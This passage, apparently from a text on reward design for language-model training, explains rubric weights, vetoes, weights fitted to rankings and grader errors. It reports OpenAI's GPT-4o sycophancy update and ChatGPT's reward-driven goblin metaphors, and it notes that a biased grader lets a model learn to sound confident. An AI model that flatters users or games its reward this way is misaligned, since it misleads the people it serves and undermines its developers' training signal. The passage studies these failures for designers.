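The example also shows why changing a reward's weights can seem to have no effect. Raising the essential weight from 1 to 5 doesn't change the order of these two responses, but raising it to 7 reverses it. A designer who tries two weights and sees no difference may have tested both on the same side of the point where the order reverses, as may have happened with the reward for short answers described earlier.

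A veto avoids the problem by taking the most serious failures out of the sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images faithfully, the reward is

R = αR_answer + (1 − α)R_rubric

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the final answer counts compared with the rubric. If the grader confirms a pitfall, the response loses the credit for both, so it can't make up for the mistake with a good layout. The veto has a cost early in training, when every attempt may contain a pitfall. All the attempts then lose this credit, and the reward is as sparse as one given only for winning.

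The grader can also give the whole response a single score instead of using separate weights. It could then score a response very low for leaving out the ambulance, without anyone choosing a number for that omission. But the designer can't see how much tone or layout counted, or whether each counted the same amount from one response to the next. With fixed weights, anyone can redo the sum and find the flaw in the chest-pain rubric before training.

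### Fitting weights to rankings

Designers can also rank whole responses and let a program work out the weights. OpenAI did this for refusals in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). It started from the kind of instruction a company might give people who rate responses from 1 to 7. For a request the model should refuse, a short apology with a statement that it can't help gets 7. Each undesirable quality, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the score by a point, and a refusal that contains disallowed content gets 1.

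The researchers split such policies into propositions that are true or false of a response, for example that it contains an apology or that it is judgemental. Rules then ranked the combinations of propositions from better to worse. OpenAI already had a reward model, a network that scores responses, which was trained to measure only helpfulness. The researchers used the rankings to fit a second reward, based only on the propositions, so that the combined reward would put responses in the order the rules gave.

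Suppose the helpfulness model gives 4 to a response that complies with a dangerous request and 1 to a polite refusal. If the helpfulness and safety rewards are added, the safety reward has to favour the refusal by more than 3 for the refusal to get the higher total. A person choosing weights for apologies and judgemental language couldn't know this without looking at the helpfulness scores. The fitted weights are right only for that helpfulness model. If a new version gives the same responses 8 and 1, a safety margin of 4 is no longer enough.

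*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses the same idea on a rubric with 329 items. The model in training scores sample responses on each item and also ranks the responses overall. A linear model then finds the fixed weights that best reproduce the ranking. With a rubric based on Gemma or Qwen, the weighted sum of the item scores agreed with established reward models on a test of helpfulness and harmfulness about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS.

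Many of the 329 items rarely or never came up in the experiments, so the rankings gave little information about their weights, much as the written reward in the inverse reward design example gave none about lava. Rare behaviour can be the most harmful, so a developer may need to write sample responses that contain it or set those weights by hand. Fitting also can't correct errors in the judgement used to rank the responses. If the model that ranked them overvalues a friendly tone, the fitted weights will reward that tone too much.

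### When one reward changes a deployed model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first admitted, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained in more detail, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, that the training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

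OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

This can happen even if nobody touches the main reward. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 1 point more than a flattering one, and three other changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering reply. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.6, and with any two, by 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

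OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The accounts don't include the weights, so readers can't tell how large the user-feedback reward was compared with the main one. A thumbs-up is also a stand-in for whether a reply helped. Making the reward smaller would limit the damage, but the reward would still favour replies that please people over replies that help them. Among other changes, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

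OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Responses with that personality therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

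To find the cause, OpenAI compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher. The developers had wanted playful language and had written no rule favouring goblins, but the reward gave creature metaphors particularly high scores.

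The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for further training. Removing a reward may therefore not remove the habits a model learned from it. OpenAI withdrew the personality, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

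### Wrong weights or wrong verdicts

The audit showed only which responses the goblin reward scored higher, not whether the reward was too large. A smaller weight would have slowed the spread of goblins, but the reward would still have counted them as good style. The same distinction applies to rubrics, where the weight sets how much a criterion counts and the grader decides whether a response meets it.

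A developer can tell grader errors from weight errors by having people check the grader's verdicts on responses that scored well but look bad. If the verdicts are wrong, the grader needs work. If they are right, the developer can keep them fixed and recompute the scores with other weights. If no reasonable weights give the bad response a low enough score, the rubric is probably missing a criterion. The score for the response without the ambulance reflects a weight error, because every verdict on that response is correct.

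Random mistakes by the grader have much the same effect as a smaller weight. Suppose a criterion has weight w, and the grader misses it in a fraction m of the responses that meet it and wrongly finds it in a fraction e of those that don't. On average, meeting the criterion then raises the weighted total by

w(1 − m) − we = w(1 − m − e)

With a weight of 5, m at 0.1 and e at 0.3, the effective weight is 3. Raising the written weight to about 8.3 would bring the effective weight back to about 5. This would not help if the mistakes followed a pattern, for instance if the grader accepted any response that sounded confident. The model could then learn to sound confident, and a larger weight would increase the reward for doing so.

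It is easy to misjudge whether a model has abstained, because it may write a sentence or two before saying that it doesn't know. Moon compared a language-model grader with a fixed rule that looked for an abstention in the first sentence. For one model, the grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, and the rule counted 1%. In a separate check of 60 replies on which the two methods disagreed, the grader matched the human-checked labels for 86.7% of the replies and the rule for 10%.

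With the penalty for wrong answers, such a mistake changes when it pays to guess. If the grader marks a fraction a of abstentions as wrong answers, abstaining earns −aL on average instead of 0. Answering is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)L > −aL

which simplifies to p > t(1 − a). A designer who wants a threshold of 75% and sets the penalty to 3 will get one of 37.5% if the grader misses half of the abstentions.
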